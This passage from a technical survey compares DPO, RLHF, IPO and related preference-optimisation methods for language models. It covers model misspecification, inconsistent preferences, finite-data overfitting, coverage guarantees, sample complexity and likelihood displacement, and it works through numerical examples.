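The paper's main example of a restricted policy uses the same policy class as above, with different rewards. Responses 1 and 2 both have reward 12, response 3 has reward 0, β is 1, and θ must lie between −2 and 2. Moving θ away from 0 in either direction makes response 3 less likely, but it also makes the policy arbitrarily favor one of two equally good responses. The RLHF objective is still highest at θ = 2 and θ = −2, where it equals 9.93 and response 3 has a probability of 12%.

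DPO stays at θ = 0 when all pairs appear equally often, so it still produces response 3 a third of the time and scores 8. Annotators choose between 1 and 2 at random, which the implicit reward can match only at θ = 0. Comparisons of 1 with 3 push θ up as strongly as comparisons of 2 with 3 push it down. Gopalan and colleagues object that this example depends on a symmetric reward. In their own example, the reward has no such symmetry, and DPO makes the policy worse than the starting policy.

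In online DPO, annotators judge new pairs sampled from the current policy. Shi and colleagues propose a sampling scheme for it, PILAF, that makes the gradient approximate that of the RLHF objective when the implicit reward is close to the true one. Online DPO still returns to θ = 0 in this example. At θ = 1, for instance, comparisons of 1 with 2 pull θ back about twice as strongly as comparisons of 1 with 3 push it up. The policy can avoid the bad response only if its implicit reward gets the difference between two good ones wrong, and the DPO loss penalises this error wherever the pairs come from.

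DPO has the advantage instead when the policy class is unrestricted but the reward model can express only rewards of the form (φ, −φ, 0), plus a constant. Suppose the true rewards for the three responses are 1, 1 and 0, with β = 1 and a uniform reference policy. The best fit has φ = 0, so the reward model gives every response the same score and RLHF returns the reference policy. DPO finds the true optimum, which produces response 3 only 16% of the time.

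If the policy and reward classes are both too small but can express the same rewards, RLHF and DPO reach the same suboptimal policy because they minimise the same loss over the same set of functions, as in Swamy and colleagues' theorems. Online DPO can do better than either. Shi and colleagues set the rewards to 24, 12 and 0 in the class where θ lies between −2 and 2. When all pairs are equally frequent, DPO and RLHF both arrive at θ ≈ 0.76 and score 15.6. Online DPO, with both responses sampled from the current policy, reaches θ = 2 and scores 20.3.

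The projection explains why, because online sampling changes the weights n(i, j) as the policy changes. When response 1 becomes more common, more pairs include it, and the class can fit those pairs by raising θ further. The comparisons of 2 with 3, which pull θ down, become rare. The same sampling also helps with rewards of 1, 2 and 0, where θ settles at about −0.87 and the objective reaches 1.152, close to the best possible value of 1.154. So online data can remove most of the damage from a bad mixture of pairs, but they cannot help when the class forces a trade-off that the loss weights differently from the objective.

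When the two classes are both too small and one contains the other, Shi and colleagues give some examples in which RLHF does better and others in which DPO does. Some are contrived. In one, the true rewards are 1, 1 and 0, with β = 0.1, and RLHF can express only one reward, (0.1, −0.1, 0). The values for responses 1 and 2 are wrong, but the resulting policy produces response 3 less often than the reference policy does and scores 0.729. DPO can choose from a larger set but stays at the reference policy, which scores 0.667. In another example, a larger reward class makes RLHF worse than DPO, but only by about five millionths.

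Shi and colleagues conclude that the gap between the methods reflects the quality of the rewards they learn, whether explicit or implicit. In the example with a single wrong reward, DPO's implicit reward predicts people's choices better, but its policy is worse. Quality therefore depends on whether the policy class can use the learned reward to do well on the true one, and not simply on how accurately the learned reward predicts choices.

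### Why a policy has a harder target than a reward model

It is uncertain which of the four cases describes real language models. Shi and colleagues argue that a policy is more likely to be misspecified than a reward model of the same size, because it has to represent something more complicated. A policy writes one token at a time, so its early choices must account for what is likely to follow, while a reward model scores a finished response.

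The closed form for the optimal policy also holds for each token, with a quantity q in place of the reward. For the last token, q is the reward of the finished response. For an earlier token,

q(token) = β log Σ ρ(next) exp(q(next)/β),

where the sum runs over every possible next token and ρ(next) is its probability under the reference policy. Working backwards from the end of the response gives q for every token.

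Suppose a response has two tokens, and its reward is 2 if the second token is good and 0 otherwise. The reference policy begins with A or B equally often. It then writes a good second token 10% of the time after A and 50% of the time after B. With β = 1, q is log(0.1e² + 0.9) ≈ 0.49 for A and log(0.5e² + 0.5) ≈ 1.43 for B. The optimal policy therefore begins with B about 72% of the time.

The reward depends only on the second token, so the reward model has to learn only a rule about that token. The policy also has to learn how the reference policy usually continues after each first token. If the reference policy were equally likely to write a good second token after A and after B, the optimal policy would begin with A half the time and with B half the time, even though the reward would be the same.

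The policy in RLHF has the same target, so a separate reward model does not make the optimal policy easier to express. But the reward model can still be right when the policy class is too small to contain the optimal policy, and reinforcement learning can then search for the best policy in that class. Shi and colleagues suggest that this is why developers can sometimes use a small reward model but need a large policy.

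This argument is about how complex the two targets are. It does not show that a transformer of a particular size can represent one but not the other. The extra complexity can also increase the number of comparisons DPO needs, even when the policy class contains the optimum.

### Preferences that no reward can represent

In the examples so far, the annotators have followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, but the trained models have been too small. Wills and colleagues study the opposite problem, in which no set of rewards fits the preferences.

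Let f(1, 2) be the log-odds that people prefer response 1 to response 2, which is log[p/(1 − p)] for a preference probability p. Under the Bradley-Terry model it equals r1 − r2. Going round a triangle of three responses, the rewards cancel:

f(1, 2) + f(2, 3) + f(3, 1) = (r1 − r2) + (r2 − r3) + (r3 − r1) = 0.

Wills and colleagues define the triangle-curl as the average square of this sum over prompts and triples of responses drawn at random. Squaring prevents positive and negative sums from cancelling. They prove that the triangle-curl is zero exactly when preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, provided swapping the order of the two responses does not change anyone's choice and no choice is certain.

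People can have a consistent ordering and still violate this condition. Suppose they prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each with probability 0.7, so the log-odds are 0.847 for each pair. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of preferring A to C would have to be 0.847 + 0.847 = 1.695, or a probability of about 0.845. The sum round the triangle is 0.847 + 0.847 − 0.847 = 0.847, instead of the zero the model requires.

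Such preferences can arise even when every individual is consistent. If 70% of annotators always rank the responses A, B, C and the other 30% always rank them C, B, A, then pooling their choices gives a probability of 0.7 that A is preferred to B, B to C, and A to C. Replacing the logistic function with another increasing curve wouldn't help, because the reward difference between A and C would still have to be twice the difference between A and B, even though the two probabilities are the same.

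A reward in this stronger sense can exist even when the triangle-curl is nonzero. Suppose people perceive rewards with normally distributed errors, and they prefer A to B with probability 0.7 and B to C with probability 0.7. They then prefer A to C with probability 0.853. The log-odds around the triangle sum to about −0.06 instead of zero, so the Bradley-Terry model is close but not exact.

Suppose A is preferred to B, B to C, and A to C, each with probability 0.7, and all pairs are equally frequent. The best-fitting rewards for neighbouring responses are then about 0.576 apart, which gives predicted probabilities of 0.64 for the neighbouring pairs and 0.76 for A against C. The average loss is 0.619, slightly above the 0.611 of a predictor that could assign 0.7 to each pair, and the fitted rewards still put the responses in the right order. Circular preferences, with A over B, B over C and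 C over A at 0.7 each, are more damaging because the best fit gives all three responses the same reward, so DPO leaves the reference policy unchanged.

A larger network cannot remove this error. DPO gives each response one score for a given prompt and compares responses by subtracting their scores, so its predicted log-odds always add up to zero around any triangle of responses. Wills and colleagues prove that the lowest achievable excess loss is at most the triangle-curl divided by 24, plus the error from limited network size. They also prove that if people's preference probabilities and the model's predictions all stay between δ and 1 − δ, the excess loss is at least δ²/6 times the triangle-curl.

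Two-stage RLHF has the same problem, because its reward model also assigns one score to each response. Inconsistent preferences alone therefore don't make DPO differ from RLHF.

Inconsistent preferences do make both methods sensitive to which pairs annotators compare, even when the model classes are unrestricted. With a uniform reference policy and β = 1, A has a probability of 0.53 in the example above when all pairs are equally frequent. This rises to 0.62 if annotators compare only neighbouring responses, and falls to 0.48 if almost all comparisons are between A and C. RLHF with a reward model trained on one mixture of pairs would therefore produce a different policy from DPO trained on another, however much data each had.

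A model that reads both responses together could represent 0.7 for all three pairs but would not provide a single score for reinforcement learning to maximise. Wills and colleagues leave to future work both richer preference models and a method for estimating the triangle-curl from data. Their theorems therefore show that the error exists, but not how large it is in the datasets developers use.

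## Statistical theory: what changes with finite preference data

With unlimited data, the fraction of annotators who choose a response equals the true preference probability. A real dataset usually has only one label for each pair and contains almost none of the responses a language model could write. A single label looks like a certain preference, and the DPO loss doesn't constrain responses outside the dataset, so some of its minimisers are policies nobody would want. Finite data can also cause a milder difference between the two methods if one needs more comparisons than the other to learn the same thing.

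### One label per pair

Suppose annotators prefer response A to response B 80% of the time. With many labels for this pair, the logistic loss has its minimum at an implicit reward margin of ln 4 ≈ 1.39, which predicts the 80% preference rate. With a single label in favour of A, the loss at margin m is −log σ(m). It is 0.223 at the correct margin and 0.007 at a margin of 5, and it keeps falling towards zero as the margin grows. One time in five, the single label favours B, and minimizing the loss then pushes the margin towards minus infinity.

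A few more labels reduce the problem but do not remove it. Five annotators would all agree about this pair 33% of the time, and ten would do so 11% of the time. When they all agree, there is still no finite best margin.

With one label per pair, changing β does not move the minimum of the loss. The implicit margin is β times the change in the log-ratio of A's probability to B's, so an infinite margin requires an infinite change for any positive β. A margin of 5 requires the log-ratio to change by 5 if β = 1 and by 50 if β = 0.1, but B's probability is zero at the minimum in both cases.

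An unrestricted reward model has the same problem when it learns from the same label. But developers can limit its scores before the second stage begins, and any finite reward changes the log-ratio by a finite amount. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) attributes this argument to Azar and colleagues, who warned in 2023 that removing the learned reward also removes an important source of regularisation. Without that regularisation, DPO can converge to a policy that always gives the same response.

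### IPO: a squared loss with a finite target

Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimization (IPO) as a remedy. It replaces the reward in the KL-regularised objective with a win rate, which is the probability that people prefer the policy's response to one from a fixed policy μ. The objective is

expected win rate − τ × KL(policy, reference policy),

where τ plays the part of β. This doesn't require the Bradley-Terry model. A win rate also lies between 0 and 1, whereas DPO's implicit reward has no upper limit and can overwhelm the KL penalty, as *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) points out.

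The optimal policy has the same closed form as before, with the win rate in place of the reward. If μ produces A and B equally often, A's win rate in the example is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65, counting a comparison of A with itself as half a win. B's win rate is 0.35, so the optimal policy increases the log-ratio of A to B by 0.3/τ.

Nobody knows the true win rates, but IPO can reach the same answer from labelled pairs. Let h be the amount by which the policy has increased the log-ratio of the preferred response to the dispreferred one. The IPO loss for one comparison is

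(h − 1/(2τ))².

If 80% of labels favour A, the average IPO loss is lowest when the log-ratio of A to B has increased by 0.3/τ, which is the correct increase. With a single label for A, the loss is lowest at an increase of 0.5/τ. This error is finite, and τ controls its size. For τ = 1 and a reference policy that produces only A and B, equally often, IPO gives A a probability of 62% after one label and 57% after many. DPO would give A a probability of 100% after one label, whatever the value of β.

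Azar and colleagues also ran a synthetic experiment in which DPO overfitted and IPO did not, according to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024).

IPO has a different optimum from RLHF. In the earlier example with reference probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and rewards 0, ln 2 and ln 4, the optimum of RLHF and DPO at β = 1 is (0.263, 0.316, 0.421). If μ is the reference policy, the win rates against it are 0.39, 0.55 and 0.70, and IPO with τ = 1 gives (0.445, 0.313, 0.242). Reducing τ to 0.23 gives (0.267, 0.321, 0.411), which is close to the RLHF optimum. No value of τ makes the two match exactly, because the rewards are evenly spaced and the win rates are not.

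*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) criticises IPO for setting the same finite target for every labelled pair. A pair on which 55% of people agree gets the same target as one on which 99% agree, so the target is too high for the first and too low for the second. With one label per pair, the dataset doesn't show how much people agree, so a model could only distinguish these pairs by generalising from similar ones.

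IPO also shares a limitation with DPO. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that the loss controls the ratio between two responses' probabilities but not the probability of either. If the reference policy gives each response 10%, a policy that gives them 16.5% and 10% has the same IPO loss as one that gives them 0.0165% and 0.01%, even though the second has moved almost all of their probability to other responses.

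### Minimisers that abandon the preferred responses

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) describes every minimiser of the DPO loss in a simple case where each pair has one label, no response appears in more than one pair, and the policy has a separate parameter for every response. The loss approaches its minimum when the probability of every dispreferred response goes to zero and every preferred response keeps some probability, however small.

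Suppose a reference policy gives each of five responses, A to E, a probability of 0.2. Annotators have preferred A to B and C to D, and nobody has compared E with anything.

| | A and C, each | B and D, each | E | DPO loss per pair (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | 0.45 | 0.00000045 | 0.10 | 0.000001 |
| Second policy | 0.001 | 0.000000001 | 0.998 | 0.000001 |

In both policies, each preferred response is a million times as likely as the response it beat, so the loss is the same. But the second policy almost always writes E, which no annotator has judged. With β = 0.1, the ratio would have to be 10^60 to reach the same loss, but the loss still wouldn't constrain E's probability. Fisch and colleagues conclude that β can affect how quickly an optimiser approaches such a policy but can't change what it converges to.

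A language model doesn't have a separate parameter for every response, so changing one probability affects many others. Fisch and colleagues argue that their assumptions are still fairly realistic, because each pair has few labels and a model can have billions of parameters, far more than there are comparisons. A large model can therefore plausibly fit every label, but we can't infer from this whether training would end near the first policy or the second.

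Their remedy is to bring back an explicit reward model but keep the training offline. They first fit the reward model, then train the policy so that its implicit reward margins match the reward model's. For a pair of responses the loss is

[reward difference − implicit reward difference]².

The targets are finite because a network's scores are finite. The pairs need no human labels at this stage, so developers can generate as many as their budget allows. Fisch and colleagues prove that the minimiser is the RLHF optimum for the given reward if the pairs cover every prompt and every response. They describe IPO as the special case in which the preferred response has a reward of 1 and the dispreferred response has a reward of 0.

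This moves the difficulty to the reward model, which has to be trained on the same labels. Fisch and colleagues therefore also optimise for the worst case among several plausible reward models. They show that this amounts to adding a KL penalty with its arguments in the opposite order from RLHF's. The penalty averages over the reference policy's responses, so it grows when the trained policy gives very low probability to a response that the reference policy would produce. For the two policies in the table, the penalty is 5.0 and 9.4, so it favours the first even though their DPO losses are equal.

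Fisch and colleagues tested these methods on summaries of Reddit posts, using training sets in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. Distillation, particularly the pessimistic version, did better than DPO and IPO when the data had a length bias, and about as well without one. These results are evidence that an explicit reward can make offline training more robust. They don't show that infinite margins explain the difference, because a length bias would skew DPO's results even with finite margins.

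### A response that nobody compared

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) uses an even smaller example to argue that DPO has solutions that RLHF can never produce. The example has three responses and a dataset of one comparison, in which the annotator preferred response 1 to response 2.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
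| A minimiser of the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| RLHF solution | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the policy gives responses 1 and 2 the probabilities a and b, the DPO loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β). This is zero whenever b = 0 and a is positive, so response 3 can have any probability below 1. RLHF multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β), so a response with zero reference probability still has zero probability after training. Xu and colleagues prove that every policy RLHF can obtain from a reward model that fits the comparisons also minimises the DPO loss, but this example shows that some policies that minimise the DPO loss cannot be obtained this way.

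The example relies on the reference policy giving response 3 zero probability, which violates a condition of the DPO derivation. Language models normally compute token probabilities with a softmax, which gives every token a positive probability. The argument therefore also needs checking when response 3 is rare but possible.

Let the reference policy be (0.49, 0.49, 0.02), with β = 1, and suppose the reward model has learned rewards of 5 for response 1 and 0 for response 2. Comparing these two responses does not determine the reward of response 3, so the RLHF policy depends on whatever value the reward model happens to assign it.

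| Reward of response 3 | RLHF policy |
|---|---|
| 0 | (0.993, 0.007, 0.0003) |
| 5 | (0.955, 0.006, 0.039) |
| 10.4 | (0.100, 0.001, 0.900) |

All three reward functions fit the comparison equally well. The three policies also have the same DPO loss, because each has an implicit margin of 5 between responses 1 and 2. More generally, when the reference policy gives every response some probability, any policy that does the same is the RLHF optimum for its own implicit reward. So if the reward class is unrestricted, RLHF could produce any such policy that DPO could, and Xu and colleagues' strict separation no longer holds.

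The methods can still differ in practice. Zeng and colleagues note that comparisons do not generally determine a unique reward function. A reward network and a policy network may therefore learn different ones. Developers can also constrain an explicit reward in ways that have no direct counterpart in DPO.

Such limits matter most for responses that are very rare under the reference policy. If all rewards lie between −5 and 5 and β = 1, RLHF can multiply a response's probability by at most e^10, or about 22,000. A response that starts at one in a billion can't rise above about 0.0022%. DPO can give the same response nearly all the probability, which corresponds to an implicit reward of about 20.7. At β = 0.1, however, RLHF can multiply probabilities by up to e^100, so the limit no longer constrains this response.

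Xu and colleagues say that narrow coverage is the root of the problem and that it causes errors in reward models too. They ran a small experiment with eight prompts and eight possible responses, many of which were missing from the comparisons. Both DPO and the reward model overvalued some of the missing responses. DPO raised the probability of one from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept the probabilities of the missing responses low and found the best policy. This fits the view that the data leave DPO and RLHF equally free but the two methods arrive at different policies, though one small experiment can't show how often RLHF arrives at the better one.

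### Coverage conditions for offline and online training

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, look for conditions under which each method is guaranteed to do well. They object that Xu and colleagues' example makes the annotator's choice certain, which requires an infinite reward difference, and that it lets DPO's implicit reward be arbitrarily wrong. They instead assume that the true reward is bounded and that the learned reward is accurate on average over the reference policy's responses.

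Even this is not enough for DPO. With the reference policy (0.5, 0.5, 0) again, and rewards of 0.470 and −0.916 for the first two responses, the optimal policy at β = 1 is (0.8, 0.2, 0). If both implicit rewards are too low by 0.01, the mean squared error is only 0.0001, but the policy becomes (0.792, 0.198, 0.010). It now gives about 1% probability to a response that the reference policy never produces, so the KL divergence is infinite and the KL-regularised objective is minus infinity.

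The ratio of the first two probabilities is still 4, so this policy minimises the DPO loss even with unlimited labels. The extreme result again depends on the reference policy giving the third response zero probability. If that probability were one in a billion and the response's reward were 0, the objective would be −0.15, compared with approximately 0 for the optimal policy and −0.22 for the reference policy. Moving probability to the third response would then undo most, but not all, of the benefit of training.

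Song and colleagues' guarantee for DPO assumes global coverage, which means that for some constant C, no policy gives any response more than C times its probability under the reference policy. If ε is the mean squared error of the implicit reward, the shortfall in the objective is at most proportional to C√ε. They also prove that DPO and IPO have no guarantee without global coverage.

For an unrestricted language model, C is too large for the bound to be useful. There are more than 10^510 possible responses of 100 tokens, so at least one has a reference probability below 10^−510. A policy that always writes this response requires C to be above 10^510.

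RLHF needs only local coverage, which places the same kind of limit on policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy. Song and colleagues assume that the learned reward lies between −R and R. The RLHF policy scores at least as well as the reference policy on the learned objective, so its KL penalty can't exceed its gain in learned reward. That gain is at most 2R, so the divergence is at most 2R/β. The policy therefore stays in the region where local coverage applies, and the shortfall is proportional to the local constant times √ε.

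The local constant is always finite and never larger than the global one, but it can still be very large. With R = 5 and β = 1, the divergence can be as high as 10. A policy with that divergence could give half its probability to a response that the reference policy produces about once in a billion samples. The theorem therefore gives RLHF a better guarantee than DPO, though that guarantee may still be weak.

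The comparison also depends heavily on the bound on the reward. Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF would fail in the same example if the reward model gave the third response an unlimited reward. They justify the bound by noting that developers routinely clip or normalise explicit rewards, while there is no natural way to impose such a bound on the log-ratio in DPO. They also show that DPO would have a similar guarantee if one could first discard every policy with a divergence above 2R/β. RLHF's advantage in the theorem therefore comes from controlling the divergence, and a separate reward model is one way to do that.

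Discarding policies in this way is impractical, so Song and colleagues propose hybrid preference optimization (HyPO). It uses the DPO loss on the fixed dataset and adds a KL penalty estimated from responses sampled from the current policy, which need no labels. On Reddit summaries, a model with 2.8 billion parameters won 50.5% of comparisons judged by GPT-4 after HyPO, against 44.4% after DPO. A model with 1.4 billion parameters won 46.4% after HyPO and 42.2% after DPO. The larger model's divergence from the reference policy was 49 after HyPO and 69 after DPO, and the theory predicts this reduction. Song and colleagues note that HyPO's win rates are still below published results for PPO, so controlling the divergence does not close the whole gap between DPO and PPO.

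A restricted policy class can sometimes make up for missing comparisons. Song and colleagues give an example in which three responses have the features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and the policy's log-probabilities are linear in these features. The second response's log-probability is therefore always halfway between the other two. If comparisons show that the second response is better than the first by a margin of 1, the policy must also rank the third above the second by 1. With a uniform reference policy and β = 1, DPO then gives (0.090, 0.245, 0.665), although nobody has judged the third response. Both responses in the dataset lose probability, which is correct if the true reward has the same linear form. If it doesn't, the extrapolation could just as easily favour a bad response.

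Gopalan and colleagues reply that even full coverage is not sufficient. In their three-response example from the previous section, the reference policy is uniform, so C is just 3, but DPO can still reduce the expected reward from 1 to 0.85. This is consistent with Song and colleagues' theorem, which assumes that the implicit reward is accurate. In the example, DPO's implicit reward has a mean squared error of 2 even after allowing for a shared constant, and more data would not reduce it. Coverage guarantees a good policy only if the policy class can also fit the reward.

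Gopalan and colleagues also question whether DPO would ever produce the policy in Song and colleagues' proof. The policy does minimise the loss, as the exact ratio of 4 shows. But a softmax policy initialised at the reference policy would give the third response a score of minus infinity, and no finite update could change that. The coverage theorems describe only which policies can minimise the loss.

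### How many comparisons each method needs

Even with good coverage and adequate model classes, the methods may need different amounts of preference data. Shi and colleagues construct a problem in which a reward model needs far fewer comparisons than DPO. Each response has two tokens, and the model describes the first with d features, only k of which affect the reward. A reward model has to find k nonzero parameters.

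The policy is harder to learn because, as in the earlier two-token example, the value of the likely continuation can depend on all d features even though the reward doesn't. The policy's parameter vector is therefore dense, so an estimator has no sparsity to exploit.

Shi and colleagues prove that, with n comparisons, the mean squared error in reward differences is of order k log d / n for the reward model, while no estimator for the DPO model can do better than order d/n. For d = 1,000 and k = 10, k log d is about 69, so DPO needs roughly 14.5 times as many comparisons for the same accuracy, ignoring constant factors.

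Besides sparsity, the construction assumes that both models are linear in the features and are given the correct parameters for the second token. The theorem doesn't extend directly to responses of three or more tokens, though Shi and colleagues expect the same difficulty there. The lower limit for DPO also requires n to be at least of order d², which is a million comparisons in this example.

The reward model's estimator matters even more. The rate k log d / n holds for an estimator that finds the best set of at most k features. With 1,000 features there are about 2.6 × 10^23 sets of ten, too many to check. Shi and colleagues also analyse a practical estimator that penalises the sum of the absolute values of the parameters. Its guaranteed error is of order √(k log d / n), or about 0.008 for a million comparisons, which is worse than DPO's 0.001.

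The practical estimator's guarantee is weaker than d/n for every n at which the lower bound for DPO applies. This doesn't mean the estimator is worse, because an upper bound can be far above the true error, but an advantage is proven only for the exhaustive search. Developers usually fit reward models by maximum likelihood with no sparsity constraint, and the theorem doesn't establish an advantage for that method either.

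Real rewards may also be less sparse than in this example. Shi and colleagues cite work by Yao and colleagues in which an effective reward model used between 4.2% and 7.5% of its features. For d = 1,000, that level of sparsity would reduce the advantage from a factor of 14.5 to between 1.9 and 3.4.

A better reward doesn't guarantee a better policy, so Shi and colleagues also prove a result for the KL-regularised objective. RLHF's shortfall is at most of order √(dk log d / n), again with exhaustive search, while DPO's is at least of order d²/n. At a million comparisons, these are about 0.26 and 1.0. The DPO bound falls faster as n grows, and the two are equal at about 14.5 million comparisons. Beyond that, the bounds no longer guarantee that RLHF is better.

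No such gap exists when a single feature vector describes the whole response. Shi and colleagues point out that the reward model and the policy then have the same optimal parameters, so the methods need the same number of comparisons.

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, study this simpler kind of model but let the reward and the policy have different numbers of features, d_R and d_P. They measure performance by expected reward without a KL penalty. Finite data contributes a shortfall of order √(d_R/n) for RLHF and d_P/(βn) for DPO. A smaller β increases this shortfall for DPO because it makes each comparison less informative about the policy's parameters.

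For d_R = d_P = 1,000, a million comparisons and β = 0.1, these bounds are 0.032 for RLHF and 0.010 for DPO. If the features are the same and the reference policy belongs to the same class, both methods fit the same logistic loss and arrive at the same policy, so DPO's smaller bound can't reflect a real advantage in that case. The dimensions are more informative. If we choose β = √(d_P/n), as Nika and colleagues suggest for the comparison, DPO's bound becomes √(d_P/n), and the method with fewer parameters to learn has the smaller bound.

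In Nika and colleagues' analysis, the KL penalty itself adds a larger error to both methods, of order β times the divergence of the best policy from the reference policy. If the best policy always produces a response that the reference policy produces once in a thousand times, the divergence is 6.9. At β = 0.1, the error is about 0.69 on a scale where rewards run from 0 to 1. The difference between 0.032 and 0.010 is small by comparison.

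The table gives the figures for a million comparisons, with d = 1,000 and k = 10. These figures omit constant and logarithmic factors that the theorems do not specify, so only large differences within a row are meaningful.

| Result | What it measures | RLHF or its reward model | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, exhaustive search | Squared error in reward differences | at most 0.00007 | at least 0.001 |
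| Shi and colleagues, practical estimator | Squared error in reward differences | at most 0.008 | at least 0.001 |
| Shi and colleagues, exhaustive search | Shortfall in the KL-regularised objective | at most 0.26 | at least 1.0 |
| Nika and colleagues, β = 0.1 | Shortfall in expected reward from finite data | 0.032 | 0.010 |

Wills and colleagues give a bound for DPO with separate terms for network size, the triangle-curl and finite data. The bound shows how slowly such guarantees improve for a neural network, though they do not compare the methods. They clip every score to between −B and B to avoid infinite margins, and Song and colleagues assume the same kind of safeguard for RLHF.

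The error from finite data has two parts. The first measures how easily the network can fit random labels, and it usually grows with the network. The second is 2 log(1 + e^(2B)) × √(log(2/α)/(2n)), where n is the number of comparisons and α is the probability that the bound fails. For B = 5 and α = 5%, the second part alone is 0.27 with 10,000 comparisons and 0.027 with a million. An error of 0.27 is large compared with 0.693, the logistic loss of a policy that has learned nothing.

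The error from the size of the network is even harder to reduce. It depends on d, the number of dimensions that describe a prompt and a response. If d = 1,000 and the best score function is as smooth as the theorem allows, halving this part of the bound requires the product of the two numbers that set the network's depth and width to grow by a factor of about 10^75. Real networks evidently learn much faster, presumably because language has structure that the theorem does not assume. The bound is more useful for separating the sources of error than for predicting how many comparisons a developer needs.

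## Analysis of gradient descent: which policy training reaches

Coverage and sample-size theorems describe every policy that minimises the DPO loss, including policies that give the preferred responses almost no probability. Gradient descent reaches only one of these minimisers, or stops before reaching any. The outcome depends on the gradient, how the network's shared parameters link the probabilities of different responses, which pairs appear in training, and when the run ends.

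### The DPO gradient

Let m be the implicit reward margin between the preferred and the dispreferred response. Differentiating the loss, −log σ(m), gives

gradient = −β σ(−m) × [∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x)].

Gradient descent moves the parameters against the gradient, so each small step increases the log-ratio of the preferred response's probability to the dispreferred one's. The bracketed term sets the direction of the step, and βσ(−m) scales its size.

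At the start of training the policy equals the reference policy, so the margin m is 0 and every pair has a weight of β/2. The weight falls to 0.047β at a margin of 3 and rises to 0.953β at a margin of −3. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly. The weight is positive at every finite margin, so the gradient from a pair with a single label always favors a larger margin.

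The reference policy affects only the weight, so it can slow training on a pair but cannot change the direction of that pair's update. That direction depends only on the difference between two log-probabilities, so the gradient does not control how much probability goes to other responses, or which ones receive it.

### How a preferred response loses probability

A softmax turns a list of scores, called logits, into probabilities proportional to their exponentials. Suppose there are three responses, one preferred, one dispreferred and one that no annotator has seen, and that β = 1. In the first model, a single parameter θ sets the three logits to θ, 0 and 3θ. In the second, each response has its own logit. The table shows a step that raises the log-ratio of the preferred to the dispreferred response by 0.5 in each model.

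| | Preferred | Dispreferred | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Shared parameter, θ moves from 0 to 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Separate logits, which move by +0.25, −0.25 and 0 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

The DPO loss falls from 0.693 to 0.474 in both models, but in the first the preferred response loses almost a third of its probability. This happens because the margin can only be increased by raising θ, which raises the unseen response's logit three times as fast as the preferred one's.

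With separate logits this can't happen. The gradient of the log-ratio raises the preferred logit, lowers the dispreferred one by the same amount and leaves the others unchanged, so the preferred response gains probability at any step size. This also holds when a prompt has several dispreferred responses, as long as the same response is preferred in every comparison.

With the shared parameter, the loss falls throughout training, but the preferred response gains probability only while its feature, 1, is above the average feature under the current policy. That average starts at 4/3, so the preferred response loses probability from the start. If the reference policy instead gave the unseen response 1% and the other two 49.5% each, the average would start at about 0.53. The preferred response would then rise to 66% at θ ≈ 1.07 but fall to 11% by θ = 3, when the unseen response would have 89%.

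### Similar responses and likelihood displacement

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) coined the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the average log-probability of preferred responses while the loss decreases. They call it benign when the probability shifts to responses that are about as good, and catastrophic when it shifts to much worse ones.

Researchers had previously blamed limited model capacity, interference between many training examples, or long responses. Razin and colleagues removed most of these complications by training on one prompt at a time, with single-token responses in which the model said whether it agreed with a statement. They first fine-tuned three models on the preferred answers, then ran DPO. The table gives the probability of the preferred token before training and at its lowest point, averaged over ten prompts.

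| Model | Preferred over dispreferred | Probability of preferred token | Opposite or different answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | none reported |

In the last row, the probability moved mostly to other spellings of the same answer, such as lowercase "yes". This kind of displacement is harmless, even though the drop is the largest in the table.

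The explanation has the same form as the example with θ. A language model summarises the text so far as a list of numbers, the hidden embedding h, and every token z has a fixed-length vector of its own, the unembedding W(z). The token's logit is the inner product of the two. If y+ and y− are the preferred and dispreferred tokens, a gradient step on the log-ratio moves h in the direction W(y+) − W(y−). The logit of any other token z then changes in proportion to

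⟨W(z), W(y+) − W(y−)⟩.

The shared-parameter model is the case in which h is a single number, θ, and the unembeddings are 1, 0 and 3.

The formula also suggests why training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can make it answer "Yes". In a simplified picture, the three unembeddings lie on a line from denial to agreement, with "Never" at −3, "No" at −2 and "Yes" at 2. The direction from "Never" to "No" is therefore also the direction towards agreement. If all three tokens start with a probability of one third, a step of 0.5 in that direction raises "Yes" to 82% and cuts "No" to 11%.

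A real model also trains the unembeddings, and that part of the update behaves more like an update to separate logits. Razin and colleagues prove that the preferred token's probability rises less, or falls more, when W(y+) and W(y−) have a larger inner product and when the unembeddings of other likely tokens align more with W(y+) − W(y−). Their analysis treats every hidden embedding as a freely trainable parameter and assumes very small steps.

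For longer responses the hidden embeddings matter as well. Razin and colleagues derive a score from them, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES). Let S+ be the sum of the hidden embeddings along the preferred response and S− the sum along the dispreferred one. The score is

CHES = ⟨S+, S−⟩ − ‖S+‖².

If S+ = (3, 1) and S− = (4, 2), the score is 14 − 10 = 4. If S− is (1, 3) instead, the score is 6 − 10 = −4. A higher score means the model represents the two responses more similarly, for which the theory predicts more displacement.

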